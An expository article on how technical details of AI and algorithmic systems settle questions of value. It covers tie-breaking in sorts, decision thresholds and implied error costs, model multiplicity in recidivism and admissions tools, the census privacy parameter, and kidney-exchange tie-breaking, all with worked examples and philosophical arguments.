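# Value choices hidden in numerical and implementation details of AI systems

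## What it means for a numerical detail to settle a question of value

An AI system contains many small technical settings, such as the score at which it raises an alarm, the number of decimal places it keeps, and the rule it follows when two options are tied. Most make no difference to anyone. Some determine who gets a service or who falls under suspicion, and in a system with several aims, a setting can determine which aim takes priority. A setting is value-laden when its alternatives would distribute benefits, harms or errors differently among people, or would rank one value above another. Developers often choose such settings for convenience or keep the defaults, without recording a reason.

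Suppose a college has 10 scholarships and 100 applicants. Software scores the applicants, sorts them from highest to lowest, and gives scholarships to the top 10. Six people score above 80, twenty score exactly 80, and everyone else scores less. The six highest scorers get scholarships, and the other four scholarships go to whichever four of the tied applicants the sort happens to put first.

Many sorting routines, including Python's built-in one, keep tied items in their original order, so the order of the file determines who gets the last four places. If the file is ordered by surname, the places go to people with names like Adams and Baker, and if it is ordered by date of arrival, they go to the earliest applicants. If the programmer sorted from lowest to highest and then reversed the list, they go to the last four of the twenty in the file. The scores give no reason to prefer any of the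 4,845 ways to choose four people from the twenty. A lottery would give each person a one-in-five chance, whereas the sort guarantees places to four people and excludes the other sixteen.

A tie-breaking rule picks among equal scores. Nobody wrote one here, so the college got a default, the value a setting takes when nobody changes it. The college could instead have used a threshold, a cutoff score that determines when the system acts. A threshold of "80 or more" would admit 26 people and "more than 80" would admit six, though the two differ by only one character in code.

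The twenty applicants may tie only because the software rounds scores to whole points. With one more decimal place, their scores might range from 79.5 to 80.4, and a tenth of a point would separate winners from losers, whether or not it reflects a real difference between students.

Computers have to round some numbers because they store each one in a fixed number of bits (binary digits). In binary, the digits of 0.1 go on forever, as those of a third do in decimal. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in that order gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding them in the reverse order gives 0.6. Two students with the same three part-marks could therefore get different results under a rule that requires a total above 0.6, if their marks were added in different orders. Developers often reduce the number of bits, called the floating-point precision, to save memory and time, which makes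 the rounding coarser.

### Where the scores come from

In older software, a person writes the scoring formula. In machine learning, the developer supplies a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and past examples whose outcomes are known. Training adjusts the parameters until the formula fits the examples.

A developer measures how well a model fits with a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), a study of the tool that Catalonia's prisons use to predict reoffending, starts from the simplest loss, which counts each wrong prediction as 1 and each right one as 0, then takes the average. That average moves in jumps, so a tiny change to a parameter usually doesn't change it. Much of machine learning therefore uses a smoother loss, so that developers can calculate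 a gradient, which is how steeply the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes. Training adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the gradient, and repeats, often millions of times.

This procedure already requires someone to choose the step size, the number of steps, and whether to clip the gradient, which means cutting any value beyond a fixed limit back to that limit. The largest gradients tend to come from the examples the model currently gets most wrong, so clipping weakens the influence of those examples in particular.

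In reinforcement learning, the system instead receives a score, called a reward, for each action, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Suppose a developer adds a helpfulness reward that runs from 0 to 10 to a caution reward that runs from 0 to 1. When the two conflict, the total will mostly favor helpfulness, even if nobody said it should.

A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer chooses before training, such as the step size. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) describes the usual way of choosing one, which is to estimate the error on data held back from training, keep the value with the lowest estimate, then train again on all the data. This works well as long as the candidate values give models that differ in accuracy.

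### When accuracy cannot choose

Different numerical settings sometimes produce very different results. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) compares programs that implement the same written description of a learning method, where the description leaves several numerical settings open. On a gesture-recognition task, two of the programs scored 55.87% and a third scored 17.11%. The programs differ in more than one setting, so the gap cannot be attributed to any single one, but a developer who saw both scores could choose the higher one without making a judgment about justice.

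The harder situation is model multiplicity, in which several models are about equally accurate but treat individuals differently. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) describes every decision in development as a fork whose branches may lead to different models of similar accuracy. These decisions include which examples to train on, which facts about a person to use, and which random numbers to start from. If two branches lead to models that are 97.8989% and 97.8990% accurate, accuracy gives no usable reason to prefer either.

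Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no traits, with 25 people in each of the four combinations. People with exactly one of the traits belong in the "yes" class, and people with both or neither belong in the "no" class. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted traits and applies a threshold, can get at most three of the four groups right. Four classifiers reach this maximum accuracy of 75%, and each is wrong about a different group. Two of them misclassify a group as "yes", and the other two misclassify a group as "no". Choosing among the four therefore determines which 25 people bear all the errors and which kind of error they bear. Philosophers discuss the general problem as inductive risk.

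Accuracy limits how often equally good models can disagree. If two models disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree more often than their two error rates added together. If the best model errs at rate R and a competitor's error rate is at most ε higher, they disagree on at most 2R + ε of cases. In the miniature example the limit is 25% plus 25%, or 50%, and any two of the four classifiers reach it by disagreeing on exactly 50 people.

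Marx and colleagues then studied records of American defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave over 17% of people a different prediction. In total, 44% of people had a prediction that at least one competing model would reverse.

Those figures come from a deliberate search for the competitors that disagree most. Two ordinary competitors disagree less often. Singh and Castillo collected 78 models of similar accuracy for the Catalan data, which weighted the facts about a prisoner quite differently. Nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78, and two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time. Most disagreements were about people near the threshold, as with the twenty students on 80 points. Singh and Castillo suggest that agreement may have been higher because they required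 every model to lower a prisoner's risk score for progress in rehabilitation and to keep error rates similar across groups. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the amount of multiplicity depends partly on what the developer asks for.

The sources disagree about whether better models would eliminate the problem. Black and colleagues argue that developers often gain accuracy by using more complex models, which are more sensitive to accidents of training, so multiplicity can grow as accuracy improves. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which deals with medicine, reports that larger, more accurate models conflicted less. Both findings can be true of different data, because the 2R + ε ceiling on disagreement falls as errors become rarer, but actual disagreement can rise or fall beneath it. In medicine, equally valid models may rate the same patient as low, medium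 or high risk, and the rating can determine whether the patient gets monitoring, a hospital bed or intensive care.

There are even more options when qualified applicants outnumber the places available. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Allocation Multiplicity* that there are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants. All of these selections are equally good if the aim is to pick qualified people. Standard practice is to take the top ten scores, which produces one selection without showing that there were others.

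### Three tests

A setting can matter to people without being a hidden value choice, so it helps to ask three separate questions about each one.

- **The cost test.** Could the developer have chosen differently at little cost to the developer's own measure of success?
- **The difference test.** Would the alternatives have treated people differently, or ranked values differently?
- **The record test.** Did the setting go into use without anyone recording it as a decision about values?

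For the scholarship sort, the answer to all three questions is yes. Any four of the twenty students would have left the winners' average score unchanged, a different file order would have picked different students, and nobody wrote anything down.

The difference test determines whether a setting is value-laden. The cost test shows whether the developer had room to choose, and the record test shows whether the choice was hidden. Real settings can fail any of the three tests. The gesture programs fail the cost test because the 17.11% version is worse by the developer's own measure.

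Whether a detail passes the difference test can depend on whether one compares the model's scores or the final decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The researchers trained two models of similar accuracy on slightly different years of data and showed admissions officers a score from one or the other at random. The models put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. But when the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). The officers read the whole application, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically.

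So a setting can change most people's scores and perhaps hardly anyone's outcome. The effect on outcomes is uncertain because only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the standard error of 0.33 percentage points is consistent with an effect of about one point, which would be a quarter of a typical applicant's chance. The result is also weak evidence about systems like the scholarship software, where no person reviews the score before the decision.

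The Catalan study is a good counterexample to the record test. Singh and Castillo had 78 models and no accuracy-based reason to prefer one, so they proposed giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models assigns. Compared with their basic models, this approach (which also includes the search for models with more even error rates) wrongly flagged 28% of the people who stayed out of prison instead of 43%, and missed 31% of those who returned instead of 17%. Who bears the errors changed greatly, while the average accuracy across the two groups barely moved, from 70.0% to 70.6%. Singh and Castillo justify the choice by the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant and acknowledge that it reduces public safety, so readers can see their reasoning and disagree with it.

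### Undisclosed trade-offs, arbitrary choices and bugs

People who discover a hidden setting tend to assume that somebody chose it on purpose, that nobody thought about it, or that the software is broken. Any of these could explain the scholarship sort.

Favouring early applicants is an undisclosed trade-off if the finance office asked for it to get the money committed early, knowing that it would hurt students who needed time to gather their papers, while the college's website mentions only merit. It is an arbitrary choice if the programmer called the sorting routine and never thought about ties. It is a bug if the college's rules require a lottery among tied applicants, but the programmer shuffled a copy of the list by mistake and awarded scholarships from the original, because the software then departs from what its makers had decided.

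All three stories can produce the same four names, so an outsider who sees only the results cannot tell them apart. Even the code may not show whether the cause was the finance office's policy or the programmer's inattention. Finding out takes specifications, messages or testimony. The difference matters because each case has its own remedy. If the college chose a trade-off, it should publish and defend it. If the choice was arbitrary, someone needs to make the decision for the first time. A bug needs a repair, and the college has already decided what the repaired version should do.

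Researchers disagree about what "arbitrary" means here. Black and colleagues use it for a decision made without thought, perhaps without anyone knowing that there was a choice. They distinguish this from a random selection, which someone deliberately leaves to chance. A lottery among the twenty students would therefore be random but not arbitrary. Jain and colleagues prefer to call a model arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes, so they would not call any of several equally good models arbitrary. By their definition the scholarship sort is not arbitrary, because it filled the ten places with top scorers. But the sixteen losing students could still complain that nobody had considered how to choose among them, which is the complaint the record test detects.

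In practice, the line between deliberate and thoughtless choices is blurry. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of 80 papers by Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, adds a middle category of conventional choices, such as popular hyperparameters that developers adopt without checking whether they suit the task. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi think that few choices, if any, belong wholly to one category. Many defaults are mixed in this way, because someone once had a reason for the number but chose it for a different purpose. Conventional choices also carry their own risk, because systems whose developers copied the same setting may all fail the same people.

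The general idea is older than modern machine learning. *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, distinguishes three kinds of bias. Preexisting bias comes from society, technical bias arises from technical constraints and decisions, and emergent bias appears when people use a system in a new setting. One of the paper's examples of technical bias is a program that lines up aircraft for take-off in alphabetical order of airline. Another is a flawed random number generator that selects patients for a scarce drug and systematically favours people near the end of the database. The alphabetical queue looks like an arbitrary choice, while the drug lottery is closer to a bug, since someone had decided that patients should have equal chances and the generator didn't produce them.

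Friedman and Nissenbaum used the word "bias" only for discrimination that is both systematic and unfair. One unlucky sort in one year would not meet that definition. If a college kept its file in alphabetical order and ran the same software every year, the result would better fit the definition, because the students who lost their scholarships to a default would keep coming from the same end of the alphabet.

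## Philosophical arguments that technical parameters carry value judgments, and replies

Developers have room to choose when there are ties or equally accurate models. Philosophers of science make a broader argument, the argument from inductive risk, which applies even when there is a single best model and everyone has been careful. Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence.

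Richard Rudner, an American philosopher, published a famous version in 1953. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

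Rudner's example was a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. We would want to be much surer that the drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. More data might raise our confidence from 95% to 99%, but no measurement can show whether 99% is enough. Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, added that scientists speak with authority, so they also have to consider what happens when other people rely on their mistakes.

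Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, applies both points to machine learning, using the example of a program that detects human shapes. If the program switches on office lights, the mistakes it makes at 75% accuracy are a nuisance, but if it stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians, it should be nearly perfect. The program could be identical in both cases, so the required accuracy has to come from the consequences of error.

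Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that people who build machine-learning systems make trade-offs that reflect values, much as human decision-makers do. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg, a partial critic of this literature, quotes Biddle's list of six stages at which this happens: developers frame the problem, choose data, balance accuracy against explainability, pick a conception of fairness, choose the form of the output, and decide how much to disclose.

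### What a threshold implies about the cost of errors

Some thresholds can be converted directly into a statement of how bad false positives are relative to false negatives. This requires the model's probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that 70% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.7 are positive.

Suppose a benefits office has a model that gives the probability q that a claim is fraudulent, and its software suspends payment when q is high enough. Suspending an honest claimant is a false positive, with cost c_FP. Paying a fraudster is a false negative, with cost c_FN. Correct decisions cost nothing. Suspending a claim then has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c_FP, and paying it has an expected cost of q × c_FN. Suspension is cheaper when

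q × c_FN > (1 − q) × c_FP,

which rearranges to

q > τ, where τ = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Anyone who knows the threshold τ can use the same formula in reverse to calculate the cost ratio that would justify it, τ / (1 − τ).

| Threshold | Implied cost of a false positive, relative to a false negative |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | a quarter as bad |
| 0.5 | equally bad |
| 0.8 | 4 times as bad |
| 0.99 | 99 times as bad |

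If 1,000 claims each have a 0.7 probability of fraud, suspending them all would wrong 300 honest people, and paying them all would let 700 frauds through. An office with a suspension threshold of 0.8 pays them. That threshold implicitly treats one wrongful suspension as being as bad as four missed frauds, so 300 wrongful suspensions would be as bad as 1,200 missed frauds, which is worse than the 700 it lets through. Near the top of the scale, small changes in the threshold have a large effect on this ratio. Raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.995 roughly doubles the ratio, from 99 to 199.

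The ratio describes how the rule behaves, whether or not anyone at the office thinks the ratio is right. The office may have picked a threshold of 0.8 because it produced as many cases as its investigators could handle. A single threshold also treats an error as equally harmful to everyone, although a suspended payment does more harm to someone with no savings.

That assumption is part of the dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS falsely labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Johnson interprets the demand for equal false positive rates as an argument from inductive risk. A false alarm may do more damage to people whom the justice system already treats more harshly, and if so, labeling them as likely to reoffend should require more evidence. COMPAS's defenders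 also appeal to consequences, arguing that judges without such tools would probably make more biased decisions.

The conversion fails for scores that are not calibrated probabilities, such as the similarity scores that face recognition software gives to pairs of photos. Suppose a vendor squares every similarity score and the threshold, which changes from 0.8 to 0.64. Squaring keeps the scores in the same order, so every decision stays the same, but the formula would give a ratio of about 1.8 instead of 4.

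The chance that a match is correct also depends on facts the score leaves out, such as the size of the database. Suppose one in 100,000 comparisons between different people scores above the threshold, and the wanted person is always in the database and always scores above it. With a million photos, an average search returns the right person and ten wrong ones, so a candidate has about a 9% chance of being the right person. At the same threshold with 10,000 photos, the chance is about 91%. A police force that sets its match threshold at 0.99 has therefore chosen some balance between false matches and missed ones, but it hasn't decided that a false match is 99 times as bad as a missed one. To work out what balance it has chosen, someone would have to measure how often candidates who score close to the threshold are the right person in searches like the force's.

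### Putting the costs into training instead

A developer can also build the relative severity of errors into the loss, the number that training minimizes. Suppose false positives are four times as bad as false negatives. The developer can train normally and act when the model's predicted probability is above 0.8, or multiply the loss on every truly negative example by four and act when the output is above 0.5. If perfectly trained, the second model would output 0.8 / (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.5 for a case whose true probability is 0.8, so both methods would act on the same cases.

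Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows that this equivalence can fail when learning is imperfect. Training uses limited data, and developers usually add a penalty for complexity, which pulls predictions toward the middle. Changing the weights changes the benefit of telling cases apart relative to that penalty. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, weighted training produces predictions that bunch more closely around the average. Ordinary training followed by a suitable threshold then does at least as well for every decision about a yes-or-no outcome, provided the decision-maker uses the probabilities correctly.

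In Gans's simplest example, with numbers filled in, ordinary training gives half the cases a probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Weighted training separates them less well, so the calibrated probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.8, the ordinary model leads to action on the upper half, and the weighted model never leads to action. If the loss is 1 for a false negative and 4 for a false positive, the average loss per case is 0.25 for the ordinary model and 0.5 for the weighted one. Lowering the threshold can't restore the information that would have separated the cases, and a threshold of 0.6 raises the weighted model's average loss to 0.75.

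One of the guarantee's conditions holds for this kind of weighting only if neither weight is greater than 1. Weights of 4 and 1 express the same ratio as weights of 1 and 0.25, but with a fixed penalty for complexity they can produce different models. With weights of 4 and 1, the guarantee no longer applies, and weighting might even make the predictions more informative. So a developer who has settled the ethical question of the ratio must still choose the scale of the weights, which can affect who gets which prediction.

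Gans also describes when weighted training could be better. In one study, radiologists often overrode confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgments, even though they knew the AI's probabilities were well calibrated. If people find probabilities hard to use, a model already trained to account for how serious each kind of error is may lead to better decisions. Gans's argument is theoretical and relies on a simplified model of training, so it doesn't establish how large the losses are in real systems. But it does give a reason to prefer thresholds when people disagree about how serious each kind of error is. Anyone can read a threshold and change it later, while changing a training weight may require retraining the model.

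### The census and its privacy parameter

A fraud threshold at least has an obvious purpose. Judson and Feigenbaum (2022), in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, worry about details that outsiders may not recognize as choices at all. They describe three types:

- A heuristic model is a simplified stand-in that makes a proof or an analysis possible. Cryptographers, for example, often prove that a scheme is secure by pretending that one component behaves perfectly randomly.
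- An assumption is a technical claim that people rely on without proof, such as the claim that a certain mathematical problem is too hard for an attacker to solve, or that an aircraft's sensors read correctly. Bad sensor readings played an essential part in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.
- A parameter is a number that the inventor of an algorithm leaves for its users to fill in.

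A parameter can reduce a political dispute to a number that someone has to fill in. One published method for fair search rankings lets the user set a minimum and a maximum number of results from each social group. The algorithm finds the most useful ranking within those limits, but there is no mathematical basis for choosing them. Governments can also use parameters to carry out policy. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption by requiring short keys, which left designs that were secure in theory open to attack in practice.

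Judson and Feigenbaum's main example is the 2020 United States census. The law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential, so the Bureau used differential privacy, which usually adds carefully measured random noise to statistics. A parameter called ε (epsilon) limits how much any one person's record can affect the published results. The probability of publishing any particular set of results with your record in the data can be at most e^ε times the probability without it, and vice versa. At ε = 0, no one's record has any effect, so the statistics are useless. Raising ε allows more accurate statistics but weakens the privacy guarantee.

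The Bureau set ε to 19.61. For comparison, an ε of 1.61 is enough to cover the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time, because tails is five times as likely with the fair coin and e^1.61 is about 5. An ε of 19.61 permits a factor of over 300 million. This is a worst-case limit, not an estimate of anyone's actual risk, and Judson and Feigenbaum think that the census and other deployments have almost certainly improved privacy. Still, a limit that high guarantees an individual very little privacy. In a dispute that reached the courts, many critics complained that the Bureau had given up too much accuracy for a negligible gain in privacy, and some worried that small communities could vanish from the statistics.

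Judson and Feigenbaum name six hazards of such details, and ε has all of them:

- Obscurity and opacity. People without mathematical training may not know that the number exists or what it does.
- The pretense of formalism. A social choice can look like a mathematical result. In a document supporting its court defense, the Bureau stressed that its method was "mathematically grounded", but not that the limits were a social choice.
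- Inaccessibility. Someone who knows that the number matters may still be unable to follow how. Limits on search results are easy to explain, and large values of ε are not.
- Indeterminism and unfalsifiability. No technical definition covers everything that could count as a privacy failure, and no test can show that 19.61 was the wrong number.
- Research attention. One survey counted about 225 variants of differential privacy and gave the choice of ε a short paragraph.
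- A soft underbelly. If a law merely required differential privacy, a company could comply with an ε so large that it protected nobody.

In an earlier Bureau project, the staff member responsible drew graphs of privacy loss against accuracy, and a group picked a value of ε that gave enough accuracy. The group then tripled that value so that researchers could publish more results from the same data without going back to a committee for permission.

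By the record test, the census figure is less hidden than the scholarship sort was, because the Bureau disclosed the figure of 19.61 and defended it publicly. But many people couldn't tell how much privacy it provided.

### Could developers just report probabilities?

A popular reply to Rudner, first made by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in 1956, is that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses themselves. The makers of COMPAS could make a similar argument, because their guide for practitioners makes assessment the first of five steps and leaves the other four to the people handling the case.

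Rudner anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, and could be wrong about that too. Defenders of the reply respond that having a degree of confidence isn't the same as accepting a hypothesis. Johnson allows that software might come closer than human scientists to an ideal reasoner who only updates probabilities, but points out that most machine-learning programs go on to classify people and automate decisions. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's argument was flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. For example, somebody has to choose the two cutoffs for a risk tool that reports "low", "medium" or "high".

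The reply is partly right about the fraud threshold. The developer can provide q and let the benefits office choose τ. Choosing τ is still a value judgment, but the people making it now have the authority to do so, which seems like a real improvement.

The reply doesn't work for the census. The Bureau has to publish some set of figures, and publishing is the risky act. It also can't let each reader pick an ε, because once one reader has the precise figures, the Bureau can't make them private again.

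### Do engineers have reasons that are not about values?

Johnson also makes a more ambitious claim, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, that nobody can cleanly separate social values from epistemic values, which are those that help us find the truth, such as accuracy and simplicity. Defenders of value-free science say that only epistemic values should guide scientists. But a choice that looks simple can also favor one group. For example, US regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, because the trials hadn't accounted for average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should. Recommending one dose for everyone was simpler, but it took men as the standard case.

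Sterkenburg, writing in December 2025, thinks this argument moves too quickly from "evidence alone can't determine the answer" to "values must fill the gap", because knowledge of the subject can fill much of it. One of his examples is a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits in postal codes. Its designers kept the number of adjustable parameters small because, according to learning theory, a less flexible model is more likely to work on new examples when data is limited. They also used the fact that a feature detector that helps in one part of an image will probably help in other parts. These are reasons to expect correct answers, and people with quite different politics could share them.

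The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Sterkenburg accepts that non-epistemic choices are inevitable in practice. For example, the designers of the digit reader chose an error measure that suited their training method, and one way of setting the starting weights when others might have worked as well. He leaves open whether this kind of convenience belongs in the same category as ethical values. He also sets aside the argument from inductive risk, so his objection does not undermine the case for value-laden thresholds.

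With calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 produces the fewest errors, so someone could extend the objection to thresholds by calling 0.5 the neutral choice. But minimizing the number of errors makes sense as a goal only if both kinds of error are equally bad. The benefits office can learn from evidence how many honest people and how many fraudsters it will suspend at each threshold, but it still has to decide which outcome it prefers.

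The distinction is more useful for the census. If a statistician finds a way of adding noise that gives more accurate figures at the same ε, there are good technical reasons to adopt it, at least if no community's figures get worse. Choosing between ε = 5 and ε = 19.61 is a different kind of decision, because the higher value allows more accurate figures but gives a weaker privacy guarantee.

### Which values should count?

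If some settings unavoidably involve values, the next question is which values may influence them, and how. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls this the value demarcation problem and sorts the possible answers into five kinds. The first approves or rejects particular values, such as fairness. The second looks only at consequences, which engineers often measure by the model's performance. The third restricts the role a value can play, the fourth requires choices to meet standards that other people expect, and the fifth judges the whole social system in which the work takes place.

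Douglas answers that values may help determine how much evidence is enough, but may not serve directly as reasons to accept or reject a claim. This distinction works well for the fraud threshold. The office may choose 0.8 because wrongful suspensions do serious harm, but it may not lower the threshold to 0.6 to make the software flag a particular claimant the office has already decided is a cheat.

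Douglas's rule is less helpful for the census, since ε isn't a standard of evidence. A list of approved values doesn't help much either, because it would include both privacy and accuracy. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* proposes that any answer should, at a minimum, lead to systems that suit their purpose, users and setting. This requirement suggests questions about the census's ε of 19.61, such as whether a small town's figures are still good enough for the people who rely on them. It doesn't determine how much privacy the town's residents should give up for that accuracy.

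Even a modest requirement can count against some choices. In the Bureau's earlier project, ε was tripled so that researchers could publish additional results without anyone having to weigh each one against the loss of privacy it would cause. The increase may still have been worth it if those results were valuable enough.

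## Theory and simulation of tie-breaking

A tie-breaking rule often exists only as a side effect of a sorting routine or an optimization program. There may therefore be no number to question, unlike with the fraud threshold and the census's ε, which someone had to enter.

### Where ties come from

The simplest cause of ties is a coarse score. If software gives 10,000 applicants whole-number scores from 1 to 100, an average of 100 people share each score, so the cutoff will usually fall inside a large tied group. Small counts have the same effect. If a lender ranks borrowers by missed payments, most may have missed none or one.

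Yes-or-no scores produce the largest ties. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) studies language models that judge their own answers so that people can review the doubtful ones. Suppose a model rejects 12% of its answers and people have time to review 5%. They can't use the verdicts alone to choose which rejected answers to review. Gulati and Wunder instead rank answers by the probability the model gives to "yes", a much finer score.

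Programmers call a sorting routine stable if it keeps tied items in file order, as the one in the scholarship example does. Stability is useful because it makes results repeatable and lets someone sort by one column and then by another. But if the rows are in order of entry, it also means that whoever was entered first wins every tie.

Shuffling the rows doesn't always help, because ties also arise when software looks for the best combination of people. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school with three places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only come together. The school can fill its places in four ways: with the twins and any one of the other three, or with those three and not the twins. Gurobi and CPLEX, two commercial optimization programs, always left out the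 twins at their default settings, whatever order the applicants were in. Programmers can also create this problem themselves, since they commonly speed up such a search by ruling out some of the equally good solutions in advance.

### Tied frames in a driving benchmark

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, September 2026), a study of self-driving cars, shows how much of a selection can consist of tied items. It considers a car that runs a low-resolution object detector on every camera frame and can run a high-resolution version on only 20% of them. One way to rank the frames is by how many fewer objects the high-resolution version misses. A real car couldn't use this score, because calculating it requires running the high-resolution version first, but it is useful for testing whether better detection leads to better driving.

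The score is a small whole number, so many frames tie. The 20% budget allows 675 of the 3,376 frames. 326 frames scored above the cut and 366 scored exactly at it. Tied frames filled the other 349 places, so Cong and Luong conclude that the tie-break decided 52% of the selection.

That percentage overstates the tie-break's effect. There were 349 places for 366 frames, so any rule would leave out only 17. A different rule could therefore change at most 17 of the 675 selected frames, or about 2.5%.

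The tie-breaking rule decides much more of the selection when most scores are zero. Cong and Luong also ranked frames by how much the more compute-intensive detector improved the decisions of a simple braking controller. The controller usually did the same thing with or without that detector, so most frames scored zero. In a comparison with 2,655 frames and 531 places, frames that scored zero filled 74% of the places, or about 393. At least 2,382 frames were tied for those places, so two tie-breaking rules could fill them with almost entirely different frames.

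Row order then created false agreement between the braking controller and a second system, a planner that predicts the car's path. When frames with positive values run out, a stable sort fills every system's remaining places from the top of the same file. Suppose two systems each pick 20 frames out of 100. Each has five frames with positive values, all late in the file and none in common, and the other 95 are tied at zero. With row order, both systems fill their remaining 15 places with the first 15 frames, so their selections overlap by 75%. With separate random tie-breaks, they would share about four frames out of 20.

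Independent replication doesn't catch this error. Cong and Luong found that two implementations of their metric agreed to three decimal places whenever both used a stable sort. The metric ranked only video frames, so nobody was harmed. But if two fraud detectors both flagged the claimants at the top of the same list, an auditor could easily take the overlap as confirmation that the flags were correct.

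To compare the two systems, Cong and Luong broke ties at random, with a different random seed for each system, and averaged over eight draws. For the benchmark's own scores, they calculated the exact average over all possible tie-breaks, which is simple when the result is a sum. With 349 places for 366 tied frames, each frame gets a place with probability 349/366, so it counts for about 95% of its value. The exact averages matched the averages over 20,000 random orders to within sampling error.

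### Kidney exchanges

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with other patients. Software looks for the plan with the most transplants, and several plans often tie. If patient-donor pair B can swap with pair A or pair C, but not both, two patients get kidneys either way. Details of the software determine whether A or C is left out.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tested what happens when the public's preferences break these ties. They first asked 100 people online which patient characteristics ought to count. People named age most often, partly because the question gave it as an example, followed by health-related behavior and general health. They then showed each of 289 other people all 28 possible pairs of eight patient profiles and asked which patient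 in each pair should get a single kidney.

A statistical model turned the answers into a score for each profile. If two profiles have scores p and q, the model predicts that people choose the first with probability p / (p + q). The top profile, with a score of 1, should therefore beat the runner-up, with 0.236, about 81% of the time.

| Patient profile | Score from the survey | Evenly spaced score |
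| --- | --- | --- |
| Age 30, one drink a month, otherwise healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Age 30, one drink a month, skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| Age 30, five drinks a day, otherwise healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| Age 70, one drink a month, otherwise healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| Age 30, five drinks a day, skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| Age 70, one drink a month, skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
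| Age 70, five drinks a day, otherwise healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| Age 70, five drinks a day, skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The adapted software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the plans that reach that number, it picks the one with the highest total score, so it never gives up a transplant to favor a preferred patient.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. Both versions of the software matched about 62% of patients overall. The standard version matched patients in every profile at about that rate, while the adapted version matched those in the top profile nearly twice as often as those in the bottom one. Almost all of the change was in hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs had high match rates under both versions.

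When Freedman and colleagues replaced the exact scores with the evenly spaced scores in the last column, the results were nearly the same. Whether one patient counts four times as much as another would barely affect who gets a kidney, as long as the order stays the same and the scores only break ties.

A fixed order means that the same kinds of patients keep losing. In a follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) points out that the survey respondents often disagreed, yet fixed scores almost always matched patients with the top profile. Freedman's alternative draws a new set of preferences from the range in the survey each time a pair joins the exchange. The match rates were then between those of the standard and fixed-score versions, again with about 62% matched overall. This version also gave kidneys to patients who ranked higher in the sampled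 preferences, but that is weak evidence in its favor because it was designed to satisfy those preferences.

Individual patients can have very unequal chances under the standard software's arbitrary tie-breaking, even though it produced equal rates for all eight profiles. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) used 25 test pools built from the records of an American exchange, each with 200 pairs and 10 donors willing to give to anyone. It compared ordinary software with a lottery over the plans that help the most patients, designed to raise the lowest individual chances as far as possible. The lottery gave a one-in-five chance to some pairs that the ordinary software almost always excluded.

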